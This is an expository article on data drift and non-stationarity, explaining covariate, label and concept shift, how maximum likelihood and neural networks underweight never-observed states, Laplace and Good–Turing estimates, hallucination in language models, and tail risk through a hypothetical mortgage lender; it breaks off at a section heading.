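# Non-stationarity and data drift: how models trained on past regimes fail when unobserved states become likely

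## What changes when data drift

Data drift is a change over time in the process that produces the data a statistical model works on. Any model that predicts from past records, whether it scores loan applications, forecasts storms or filters email, depends on the conditions under which people gathered those records. While the conditions hold, past frequencies are a fair guide to future ones. When they change, the predictions go wrong, sometimes slowly and sometimes all at once, and the output may look as confident as before. Statisticians and economists study the problem as non-stationarity. Machine-learning researchers speak of distribution shift: any difference between the distribution behind a model's training data and the one it meets in use. (A distribution is a set of possible outcomes together with the probability of each.)

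Data drift is hardest to handle when a condition or outcome that does not occur in the training data becomes common. Such conditions and outcomes are unobserved states, and they are the main subject of what follows.

### Stationary processes, regimes and breaks

A process is stationary when its probabilities do not change over time. Economists often require only that the mean and the variance (a measure of spread) stay constant, which is the condition stated in *All Change! The Implications of Non-stationarity for Empirical Modelling, Forecasting and Policy*, by the econometricians Hendry and Pretis. Any stretch of a stationary record then looks like any other. Few real series are like that. The average age at death in London was around 45 in the 1860s and is now close to 80. The relative spread has changed too, since some Londoners of the 1860s lived to twice the average age and nobody does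 so today. When a series is not stationary, a probability calculated in one period need not apply in another, so an event expected once in a hundred years can start to happen once a decade.

A regime is a stretch of time in which the process that generates the data stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) formalizes this by dividing a stream of data into stable periods, each of some minimum length, with periods of change between them. The paper leaves the minimum open because it differs from field to field, so what counts as a regime depends partly on the timescale an analyst cares about. Winter and summer are separate regimes to a shop that sells coats, but parts of one regime to someone who studies the climate over centuries. A new regime need not be a new problem if it has occurred before, as seasons have, because the records already cover it.

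A structural break is a lasting and usually sudden change in the parameters that govern a process, such as its averages, slopes or spreads. Webb and colleagues give a stock-market crash as an example of abrupt change and a recession as an example of drawn-out change. A break in a variable's average level is called a location shift. Hendry and Pretis illustrate one with a series that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, until the mean drops to −5. Most values then lie between three and seven standard deviations from the old mean, and the chance of a value of −5 or lower rises from about one in 3.5 million to one half. An analyst still using the old distribution would see one seemingly extreme event after another. Hendry and Pretis add that a fat-tailed distribution, which allows for occasional extremes, would not account for such a run either.

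### A lender with thirty years of records

A hypothetical mortgage lender has thirty years of loan files. Each file records the borrower's income, employment, and loan size relative to house value at the time of the loan, and whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. The lender also has national figures for each year, including unemployment and the change in house prices. Unemployment exceeded ten percent in only one of those years, and national house prices never fell. The lender fits a model to these records to estimate each new applicant's probability of default.

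The lender is invented, but real risk models have had similar gaps. According to Hendry and Pretis, risk models at the time of the 2008 financial crisis do not seem to have allowed for location shifts.

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters to match the data. The match is usually measured by the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed data. In a simple model of unemployment, the rate has a chance q of exceeding ten percent each year, independently of other years. If it exceeded ten percent in one of thirty recorded years, the model gives that sequence a probability of q(1 − q)²⁹. This is about 0.0047 when q is 0.1 and reaches its maximum, about 0.0125, when q is 1/30. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, therefore sets q to 1/30, the observed frequency.

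Log loss expresses the same idea as a penalty, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, an outcome given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the model with the smallest total log loss on the training data also has the highest likelihood.

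The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero. A model's support can differ from that of the real process. If we fit the simple unemployment model to house prices by maximum likelihood, it sets the chance of a fall at zero in thirty, which puts a fall outside the model's support. Smoother models avoid an exact zero. A normal curve, for example, gives every value some probability, but that probability can be little better than zero, as with the one in 3.5 million above.

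### Which part of the distribution moves

Most prediction problems have inputs, written x, and an outcome, written y. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and it splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

For the lender, p(x) describes how often each kind of applicant appears, and p(y|x) is the probability that an applicant of that kind defaults. The joint distribution also factors as p(y) p(x|y), where p(y) is the overall default rate and p(x|y) describes the characteristics of defaulters and repayers. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, gives both factorizations and classifies shifts by which factor changes.

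In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a shop predicts what customers will buy from their age and income, and over the years its neighbourhood gets older. If seventy-year-olds still buy what seventy-year-olds bought before, p(y|x) is unchanged. But the shop now has to make more predictions about older customers, and these may be poor because it had fewer such customers to learn from.

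In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. The usual example is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a cough appears in 90 percent of people with the disease and 10 percent of people without it. When one person in a hundred has the disease, a patient with the cough has about an 8 percent chance of being ill. When one in five has it, the chance is about 69 percent. So p(y|x) has changed even though the symptoms have not. This is consistent with Webb and colleagues' remark that when p(y) changes, either p(x) or p(y|x) must change too.

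Concept drift is a change over time in p(y|x), the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. For example, a tax office might train a model to recognise returns that comply with the law, and parliament might then change the law. A return with the same figures can now have a different correct label. Monitoring only the inputs can miss such changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. Checking the pictures could not reveal the swap, so someone has to look at new labels.

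Researchers use these names inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected definitions of covariate shift. Most authors required p(y|x) to stay fixed, but one pair defined the term by a change in p(y|x). The paper proposed "dataset shift" as the general name and "concept shift" for the change in p(y|x). Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Limiting the term to changes in p(y|x) is more useful for telling one kind of failure from another.

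Researchers also disagree about whether to define types of shift by the direction of cause. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only when the inputs cause the outcome, and "label shift" only when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb and colleagues doubt that this helps, because many real problems mix the two directions and many learning methods use only correlations.

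Real changes seldom fit one category. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift: as the economy grows, an old rule based on applicants' income slowly stops working. But if prices rise along with wages, the same income buys less, and the link between income and default changes too. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, notes the criticism that assuming covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a combined form that arises when one follows the other. Without any restriction on the shift, the problem becomes very hard. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that they "currently consider" shifts in which both factors change "impossible to solve".

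### Familiar states and a new one

Whether the records contain anything like the new conditions matters at least as much to someone who has to rely on a model. There are three cases.

Known states may become more or less common. If self-employed applicants made up 5 percent of the lender's files and now make up 15 percent of its customers, the lender can count each old self-employed file three times and refit the model. This is the standard correction for covariate shift, which weights each record by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It works because the old files record how self-employed borrowers behaved.

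The consequences of known states may also change. Suppose self-employed borrowers defaulted at a rate of 2 percent before a change in lending policy and 5 percent after it. Reweighting the old files won't produce the new rate, but the lender knows which group to watch and can eventually correct the estimate using new outcomes from that group.

A state can also appear that the data never contained. Reweighting then breaks down. Dive into Deep Learning points out that where the old probability is zero and the new one is not, the weight "should be infinity", and there is no record to multiply by it. Webb and colleagues call one form of this "novel class appearance", in which an outcome has probability zero at one time and a positive probability later. Their example is a web page that gains a new button, which a model of users' clicks cannot predict.

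Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) give a medical example in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*. Methods that correct a diagnostic model when familiar diseases change in prevalence fail when a new disease such as COVID-19 arrives. Much of the theory of adapting models to new data does not cover this case either, since most of it assumes that the support of the new distribution lies inside that of the old. Garg and colleagues show that a model can still be adapted using unlabelled cases from the new period, provided that known diseases keep their symptoms. Estimating how common each disease has become also requires some set of symptoms that the new disease never produces and that still distinguish the old diseases from one another. Because this approach needs data from after the new disease has arrived, it cannot help forecast the disease.

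After the data drift, a classifier trained on the old data must still divide all its probability among a fixed list of categories, so it labels a new kind of object as a familiar one. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a lifelike human figure on an advertising board, which a system may confidently label a pedestrian.

Unobserved states can appear as a change in either p(x) or p(y|x), so the split between the two does not identify them. If a model is trained on photographs of cats and then shown cartoons of cats, the change is covariate shift by the textbook definition, even though the training data contained no cartoons. A fall in house prices can take either form for the lender. If the yearly price change is a model input, a fall is a value below any in the training data, and the model has to extrapolate. If it is not an input, the lender sees more defaults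 at the same incomes and loan sizes, which looks like concept drift.

A new state also tends to bring the other two kinds of change. While house prices rose, a borrower who lost a job could usually sell the house and repay the loan. Once prices have fallen far enough, the sale no longer covers the debt, so job loss, a state the lender knows well, is more likely to end in default. Borrowers who owe more than their house is worth, once rare, also become common.

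*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a case of this mixture at a large American online retailer. The company had a model to predict which new customers would buy nothing more within a year, built on people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, when no earlier offer had exceeded 20 percent off. The model was later applied to customers who arrived between October 2013 and February 2014. These customers differed from the earlier ones, and large email discounts, previously associated with a higher risk of leaving, were now associated with a lower one. Such models are usually scored by the probability that they rank a random customer who left as a higher risk than a random customer who stayed, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. This score fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network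 and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a method based on decision trees. The two groups of customers are more than a year apart, so changes other than the promotion may have contributed to the drop.

### Rare is different from unobserved

The lender's year of high unemployment is a rare state. Seeing one such year in thirty is a poor basis for estimating how often they occur, and the true frequency could easily be one in ten or one in a hundred. But the lender knows that such years occur, and it has a year of files showing which borrowers defaulted. It has no direct evidence of how often years of falling prices occur or what happens in them.

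If falling prices are absent from a lender's files, they may have been impossible under the old regime and become possible since, or they may always have been possible, at odds of, say, one year in fifty, and thirty years happened to pass without one. The formal definitions of a new class by Webb and by Garg and their colleagues describe the first case, in which the true probability is zero before the change. A lender with only a sample cannot tell which case it faces, and the term "unobserved state" covers both.

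States can also be missing from the data for reasons unrelated to time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that a lender learns whether an applicant would have defaulted only if it approved the loan. However many years its records span, they contain no repayment outcomes for groups it always turned down. This gap becomes important when the lender relaxes its rules.

Whether a state counts as unobserved also depends on how finely states are described. If income, debt and house price are recorded to the dollar, almost every applicant is a combination that no earlier file contains, and the model handles nearly all of them by treating them like similar past applicants. An unobserved state causes problems when the most similar past cases are a bad guide to it. From price rises of 1, 3 and 6 percent, the lender may be able to infer a good deal about a rise of 4 percent that it has never recorded.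 It can infer much less about a fall of 10 percent, because borrowers in difficulty could sell the house in every one of the thirty years but may be unable to after such a fall.

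## Why likelihood gives too little weight to states never observed

The mortgage lender's model put the chance of a fall in house prices at zero because thirty years of records contained none. Given a list of categories, maximum likelihood likewise assigns zero probability to any that never occurred in the data. If category j has probability pⱼ and occurs Nⱼ times in n independent draws, the likelihood is the product of the terms pⱼ raised to the power Nⱼ. A category that never occurred has exponent zero, so its term equals one whatever its probability. Raising that probability doesn't increase the term, and it leaves less probability for the categories that did occur, because the probabilities must sum to one. The likelihood is therefore largest when each category has probability Nⱼ/n, which is zero for those never observed. *Non-Bayesian Parametric Missing-Mass Estimation* (Cohen, Routtenberg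 and Tong, 2021) gives an example with a three-letter alphabet, in which the draws a, c, c lead maximum likelihood to assign probability one third to a, two thirds to c and zero to b.

Maximum likelihood gives the probability of unseen categories to the observed ones. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) states that if an event with probability p appears in a sample of n, its observed frequency averages p/(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). An event with a 1 percent chance each year has a 26 percent chance of appearing at least once in thirty years, and when it does, its observed frequency averages 3.8 percent. Otherwise the estimate is zero. These errors cancel across all possible samples, so the estimator is unbiased. But the lender has only one sample, and no thirty-year sample can produce an estimate of 1 percent.

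Under log loss, giving an event zero probability makes the loss infinite if the event then happens. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, attributes this problem to maximum likelihood's tendency to produce "overly sharp probability estimates". The problem also arises with larger samples and familiar events. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, cites a New Zealand report on cancer in 2006 that distinguished 75 types. Maori women and girls under 30 had 58 new cases that year, covering 37 of the types. Maximum likelihood would give the other 38 types zero probability in that group.

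### What it costs to reserve some probability

One remedy is to reserve 1 percent of the probability for unseen states and multiply every other probability by 0.99. This raises the log loss on each training example by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). Over the lender's thirty years, the increase totals about 0.3 nats, which lowers the likelihood by about a quarter. Over 10,000 examples, it totals about 100 nats, which lowers the likelihood by a factor of more than 10⁴³. The reserve reduces loss only when an unseen state occurs, which by definition never happens in the training data, so a fitting procedure that minimizes only training loss will always remove it.

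The comparison can reverse once the models are in use. Suppose a rival model gives unseen states a probability of one in a million. Compared with this rival, a model that reserves 1 percent for them has a loss 0.01 nats higher on each ordinary case and 9.2 nats lower whenever an unseen state occurs. Its average loss is lower if unseen states make up more than roughly one case in 900.

Testing on held-out data, which many modellers rely on to catch overfitting, only partly corrects this underweighting. If held-out years from the same regime include a rare state that the training years missed, a model that reserved some probability for unseen states will score better than one that reserved none. But those years can't include a state that was impossible under that regime.

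The data are also consistent with a wide range of reserves. Painsky describes the "rule of three", which says that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, an approximate 95 percent upper limit on its probability is 3/n. For the lender this is 10 percent a year, and at that rate thirty years without a fall would still have about a 4 percent chance. Mourtada builds a proof on this ambiguity. When every draw lands in the same category, the sample is the same whether that category is certain or another has a probability of a few multiples of 1/n. A large reserve wastes probability in the first case, and a small one risks a large loss in the second. The modeller also doesn't know which of the remaining categories is the possible one, so the reserve has to cover them all, and the potential loss grows with the logarithm of their number.

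### What happens in a neural network

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score zₖ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training lowers the log loss by moving each class's score in the direction opposite to the derivative of the loss with respect to that score. This derivative is pₖ − 1 if class k is correct and pₖ otherwise, where pₖ is the probability the model assigns to class k. A class that never occurs in training is never correct, so its derivative is always positive, and every step lowers its score by the learning rate times pₖ.

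The push weakens as pₖ shrinks, so the probability approaches zero without reaching it. In the simplest case, training directly adjusts the scores of two classes, only one of which ever occurs. If both probabilities start at one half and the learning rate is 0.1, the unseen class's probability falls to about 0.5 percent after 1,000 steps, 0.05 percent after 10,000 and 0.005 percent after 100,000. Longer training keeps lowering this probability, although the data contain no more information about the class than they did at the start.

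This argument applies to inputs like those in training. A real network computes all its scores from shared weights, so on an unfamiliar input it may give a high score to any class, including one that never occurred in training. Engineers can also halt the decline with label smoothing, which trains the network as if a small share ε of each example's label were spread evenly over all K classes. The derivative for an unseen class becomes pₖ − ε/K, so its probability settles near ε/K. With ε at 0.1 and ten classes, that is 1 percent. But this figure depends on the engineer's choice of ε and would be the same whether the class was about to become common or could never occur. Label smoothing also does nothing for a class that has no output in the network.

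### A model with K regimes has no row for the next one

Economists often allow for change with a regime-switching model. In each period the economy is in one of K states, each with its own averages and spreads, and a K-by-K table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. If the states are visible, maximum likelihood estimates these probabilities from counts of past moves, so a move that never happened gets a probability of zero. If the states are hidden, it uses weighted counts. Each row of the table sums to one over the K known states, so the probability of entering state K + 1 is zero in every future period.

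The model must still assign new data to the states it has. Suppose the lender fits two states to national house prices: a boom, with average growth of 7 percent and a standard deviation of 2, and a slow state, with average growth of 3 percent and a standard deviation of 1. Then prices fall by 10 percent. That is 8.5 standard deviations below the boom average and 13 below the slow one. Because the boom state has the wider spread, it gives the fall a far higher probability density, and the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the crash being a boom year. If booms continue with probability 0.8, its forecast for the following year is growth of 6.2 percent. The tiny density under both states could serve as an alarm, but it doesn't affect the forecast, which uses the densities only relative to each other.

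Adding a spare state doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the economy never visited that state, the state's average, spread and row of the transition table have no effect on the likelihood, and maximum likelihood sets the chance of entering it to zero. Those numbers have to come from another source, such as a prior that allows for new regimes.

### Laplace's rule

The oldest correction adds one to every count. With d categories and n draws, category j gets probability (Nⱼ + 1)/(n + d). Laplace derived the rule for two categories by assuming that every value of the unknown probability was equally plausible before any data were seen. Painsky connects it with Laplace's question of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. For the lender, the estimated chance of a fall in prices becomes 1/32, or about 3 percent. In the New Zealand data, each unseen cancer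 type gets 1/133, and all 38 together get 29 percent.

Unlike maximum likelihood, Laplace's rule has a guaranteed limit on its expected excess log loss, which is the loss beyond that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Mourtada cites a bound of ln(1 + (d − 1)/(n + 1)) for d categories and n observations, whatever the true probabilities are. The bound is 0.03 nats for the lender's two categories and 0.8 nats for the 75 cancer types, where there are few cases. Mourtada also shows that a forecaster who wants protection against unlucky samples, as well as a good average, should add more than one to each count when the required confidence is high relative to the number of categories.

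The rule's weakness is that its estimates depend on the list of categories. If the lender divides price changes into five bands, three of which never occurred, the unseen bands together get a probability of 3/35, or nearly 9 percent, although the history is the same. A category missing from the list still gets zero, and Painsky notes that there are far more than 75 types of cancer. The rule also does badly when the list is long compared with the sample, as with the possible word sequences in a language, which is why language modellers replaced it with more elaborate methods.

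### The Good–Turing estimate

I. J. Good and Alan Turing, working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, found a way to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all outcomes absent from a sample, without a list of possible outcomes. Their estimate is the share of observations that belong to a category seen exactly once. If an ecologist catches 100 butterflies and three species appear once each, the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 3 percent.

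One way to explain the Good–Turing estimate is to remove one of the 100 butterflies at random and check whether its species appears among the other 99. Three of the 100 are the only one of their species, so the removed butterfly would be new 3 percent of the time. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) states more exactly that, on average, the Good–Turing estimate from n draws equals the missing mass after n − 1 draws.

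Likelihood can produce the same answer if the model includes categories that haven't been observed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, estimate how likely a user is to meet a software defect that nobody reported in testing. They add to the usual list of categories a reservoir of infinitely many kinds of defect, each so rare that none would appear twice. Maximum likelihood then assigns every singleton (a category seen once) to the reservoir and gives the reservoir a probability equal to the share of singletons. So the zero estimate comes from combining likelihood with a closed list of categories. If there are no singletons, however, the reservoir's estimated probability is also zero.

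This method doesn't help the lender, because the estimate depends on how finely the lender records price changes. If the lender records only whether prices rose or fell, it has thirty rises and no outcome that occurred only once, so the estimate is zero. If it records each year's change to a hundredth of a percent, all thirty values are probably different, and the estimate is 100 percent. The method works when the categories are natural ones, such as species or defects, and some of them repeat. Even then, it estimates only the total probability of unseen outcomes, not what they are or how bad they would be.

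### How accurate the estimate is

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With N independent draws, and with probability at least 1 − γ, the Good–Turing estimate differs from the missing mass by no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 10,000 draws and 95 percent confidence, this margin is 0.051, or about five percentage points. An estimate of 1 percent is therefore compatible with a true value from zero to 6 percent, which is too wide a range to help someone planning for an event of that size. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes about a million draws. With the ecologist's 100 butterflies, the margin is 52 points.

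The guarantee has to cover the worst possible distribution, and typical errors are much smaller. An estimate of 1 percent from 10,000 draws is based on 100 singletons. That count usually varies by about ten between samples, which changes the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. Simulations by Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also show small average errors. With 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true missing mass 27.7 percent. The estimate was at or above the true value in just 53 percent of those simulations, so it is the conservative upper bound they describe only on average. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to find formulas whose average squared error was about 80 percent of Good–Turing's.

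### Why no method works for every distribution

An error of one percentage point is small if the missing mass, the total probability of the states never observed, is 30 percent, but it is as large as the missing mass itself if that is 1 percent. Relative error is therefore the more useful measure for rare events. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error, such as 10 percent of the true value, for all distributions, however many draws it uses.

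The proof starts from a distribution in which each outcome is half as likely as the one before, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits every outcome after the first into a pair, giving one member a quarter of the probability and the other three quarters. Either member of each pair can get the larger share, so there are infinitely many such distributions. If a sample contains every outcome up to the first member of some pair and nothing beyond it, the unseen outcomes are the second member and everything further out. Because the probabilities keep halving, everything further out has the same total probability as the pair. If that amount is one unit, the missing mass is 1¾ units when the second member has the larger share and 1¼ when it has the smaller, a ratio of 7 to 5. Both distributions can produce this sample, but an estimator gives only one answer for it, which can't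 be close to both values.

The probability of such a sample is small, but it stays above a fixed level as the data grow. Mossel and Ohannessian repeat the argument each time the sample size doubles, choosing the shares so that the estimator is wrong for that size. This gives a single distribution on which the estimator keeps failing. The proof guarantees only a relative error above one in 10,000, with a probability above one in 10,000, though they did not seriously try to improve these numbers. It therefore rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that errors are usually large. They prove a similar result for the probability that the next value will exceed every earlier one, which is the kind of question a lender asks about record losses.

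Assumptions about the shape of the distribution make learning possible again. One is a heavy tail, in which rare outcomes are so numerous that new ones keep arriving at a substantial rate, as is often true of word frequencies. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives conditions under which Good–Turing's relative error shrinks to zero. Roughly, the expected number of singletons must grow without limit as the sample grows. Another assumption is that the probabilities follow a formula with few parameters. If each outcome is less likely than the one before by the same unknown factor, the modeller can estimate that factor from the common outcomes and use the formula to calculate the probability of the rare ones. Any estimate for unseen outcomes then depends on the formula holding where there are no data to check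 it.

The draws must also be independent, or close to it. *Just Wing It* (2024) examines "sticky" processes, which tend to stay in the same state from one step to the next. If a process has a vast number of equally common states but changes state in only 5 percent of steps, the Good–Turing estimate averages 5 percent or less, even while nearly all the states remain unseen. Repeated observations of one state obscure how few states the process has visited. Economic records have this problem. One year's unemployment strongly predicts the next year's, so thirty years of records contain less information than thirty independent draws.

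### Missing mass belongs to the old regime

All these estimates assume that every draw, including the next one, comes from the same fixed distribution. The missing mass is the probability that this distribution gives to outcomes absent from the sample. The ecologist's 3 percent therefore applies only to the next butterfly from the same meadow in the same conditions. If the climate changes and species arrive from elsewhere, the share of new species could be 3 percent or 90 percent, and nobody could tell which from the original 100 butterflies. Likewise, the lender's upper limit of 10 percent covers a fall that was possible all along, but not one that a change in lending or interest rates has made likely for the first time.

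Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call their estimate for software a "snapshot", valid only for the state of the program on which it was computed.

More data from the old regime won't help, and can make matters worse. As a sample from a fixed list of outcomes grows, outcomes seen only once disappear and the estimated missing mass falls towards zero. That estimate is correct for the old regime, but the chance that the regime will end has not changed. A lender with ten million files from thirty good years has a much more precise model than a lender with ten thousand, but no more evidence about a thirty-first year under different conditions.

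An analyst could treat whole regimes as the draws and count how many kinds have occurred only once. This would still assume stationarity, but in the process that generates regimes. There would also be very few draws, and if each regime so far were unlike the others, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next regime is of a new kind would be 100 percent.

### Missing mass and hallucination in language models

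The best-known recent use of missing mass is to explain hallucination, in which language models confidently state falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) considers arbitrary facts that a model cannot work out from any rule, such as what someone ate for lunch. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that statements it generates with a given probability have that same average probability in the text it learned from. Under these and some technical conditions, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, minus the model's calibration error and some terms that are usually small.

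If a fifth of the facts in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the facts in fresh text from the same source will be new. This fraction is called the missing mass. A calibrated model has to place about that much probability on statements absent from its training text. The training text doesn't show which of those statements are true, and a birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so most of the probability goes to false statements. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, they expect a model just after its initial training to be wrong on at least 20 percent of birthday facts.

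Here the language model gives unseen statements a good deal of probability, unlike a table of counts, which would estimate zero. The model shares parameters across statements, so it can't simply give zero to everything new. Kalai and colleagues also show that if scaling a group of the model's probabilities up or down would reduce log loss, ordinary training should find that improvement, which tends to produce calibration. The total probability for unseen statements can then be about right while its division among them is mostly wrong.

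Experiments support the link between hallucination and facts seen only once. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple models that predict each item from the one before, using 10,000 film facts at a time. As the share of facts seen once rose from zero to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about zero to about 50 percent. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40 percent, because it made the models overconfident about facts they had seen. That helps when most new statements are false, but it takes probability away from new states, which is the wrong change for a forecaster who has to allow for them.

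Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate. They also show that more data alone can't prevent this while the model keeps giving such statements probability. A model can avoid hallucinating by repeating only what it has seen or by declining to answer, but then it can't produce a new and true statement about such facts.

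Unseen statements are useful only if there is some way to tell which are likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the missing mass also contains discoveries. Kalai and Vempala treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume instead that scientific knowledge narrows the unseen statements to a small set of plausible candidates. If half of those are true, a model drawing from that set will produce, on average, one discovery for each falsehood. The team trained language models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and scored the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge ended. Models made more discoveries when their training sets had more facts that appeared only once.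 Counts of such facts indicate how much probability to leave for unseen statements, but dividing it among those statements takes knowledge of the subject.

These results do not explain regime change, because Kalai and Vempala assume a stationary source of text. They stress that hallucination would occur even in an "ideal, unchanging world". They name outdated training data as a separate cause of error, and Kalai and colleagues do the same with distribution shift. If a training collection names a country's prime minister ten thousand times, that fact does not count toward the share of facts seen once, so the theory gives no reason to expect an error on it. If an election then brings in a new prime minister, the model's confident answer becomes wrong, and the right answer may appear nowhere in the collection.

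## How an unobserved state can dominate future outcomes

A mortgage can run for thirty years, so the lender needs to know the chance that house prices will fall at some point during the loan, as well as the chance that they will fall next year. If prices have not fallen in the past thirty years, the lender's estimate for a thirty-year loan could be 0, 49 or 95 percent, depending on the method it uses.

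### Thirty years without a fall

All three answers assume a constant hazard h, which is the probability of a fall in any given year if none has happened yet. The chance of thirty years without a fall is then (1 − h)³⁰.

Maximum likelihood sets h to zero, so the chance of a fall in the next thirty years is also zero.

A uniform prior, the starting assumption behind Laplace's rule, gives every h between 0 and 1 the same weight. After thirty years without a fall, each value keeps a weight proportional to (1 − h)³⁰, and multiplying by 31 makes the weights sum to one. For a given h, the next thirty years also pass without a fall with probability (1 − h)³⁰. Averaging over all values of h gives

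∫₀¹ 31(1 − h)³⁰(1 − h)³⁰ dh = 31/61 ≈ 0.51

The chance of at least one fall is therefore 1 − 31/61, or 49 percent. Laplace's rule gives the same figure when applied one year at a time. The chance of no fall is 31/32 in the first year, 32/33 in the second if the first had no fall, and so on up to 60/61 in the thirtieth, and these multiply to 31/61. Using the first year's estimate of 1/32 for all thirty years would give 61 percent. The correct figure is lower because each further year without a fall is evidence of a lower hazard.

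The 95 percent comes from the upper limit on the hazard, roughly 10 percent a year by the rule of three. Painsky derives that limit by setting (1 − h)ⁿ equal to 0.05. With n = 30, h is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 percent. At that hazard, the next thirty years also have a 5 percent chance of passing without a fall, so the chance of a fall is 95 percent.

Only the 49 percent is a forecast in the usual sense, and it depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to hazards near zero and one and lowers the forecast to 29 percent. The 95 percent is an upper limit. The lender can't rule out a hazard high enough to produce it, but has no particular reason to believe the hazard is that high.

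### Rising hazards and permanent states

The hazard may not be constant. Suppose it started near zero and has risen by 0.15 percentage points a year, perhaps because households have been borrowing more. The lender's record of thirty years without a fall would then be unremarkable, since it had a 49 percent chance of happening. If the rise continues, the chance of a fall in the next thirty years is 88 percent, compared with 51 percent under a constant hazard that made the record equally likely.

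How long the new state lasts also matters. Under the uniform prior, falls that last a single year take up an average of 0.9 years out of the next thirty. If the economy can't leave the state once it has entered, it spends an average of 9.3 of those years there. The chance of finding it there in the thirtieth year is 49 percent, compared with 3 percent for one-year falls. Bankruptcy and extinction are close to permanent. If the yearly chance of entering a permanent state is constant and above zero, that state eventually takes up nearly all of the future. A model that sets this chance to zero can therefore be wrong about almost every distant year even if it is right about every year in its training data.

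### Small probabilities and large losses

Suppose the lender loses 0.5 percent of its loan book in an ordinary year and 20 percent in a year when prices fall. If falls have a chance of 1/32 a year, the expected annual loss is

(31/32 × 0.5) + (1/32 × 20) ≈ 0.48 + 0.63 = 1.11 percent

More than half of the expected loss comes from falling prices, which occur one year in 32. If the annual probability of falling prices were 9.5 percent, the expected loss would be 2.35 percent, and falling prices would account for 81 percent of it.

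If the estimated probability of a fall is zero, the expected loss is 0.5 percent, however large the loss in a fall would be. A lender that would lose 20 percent in a fall therefore charges borrowers the same as one that would lose everything. For thirty years that charge covers the losses, and either lender can undercut competitors that charge for a possible fall. When the first fall comes, a 20 percent loss equals the losses of forty ordinary years.

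Reserves can be even more sensitive to the chance of a fall. If the lender holds enough to cover its losses in 99 years out of 100, it needs 0.5 percent of the loan book when that chance is zero and 20 percent when it is 1/32. When the chance is 0.9 percent, the lender still needs only 0.5 percent, so reserves set this way can be too small to cover losses in a state that the model includes.

The largest loss on record is often a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. Conte and Kelly (2021) discuss US hurricane damage in *Understanding the Improbable*. The best-fitting normal curve puts only 1 percent of storms above $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 exceeded that figure. The damage seems to follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a given size shrinks as a power of that size, which is slower than exponentially. If the probability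 of exceeding x shrinks as 1/x², losses that break the record average twice the old record. Hurricane intensity behaves differently. Hurricane Patricia broke Wilma's record for low central pressure by only 1.1 percent.

### Prices that reflect an event missing from the record

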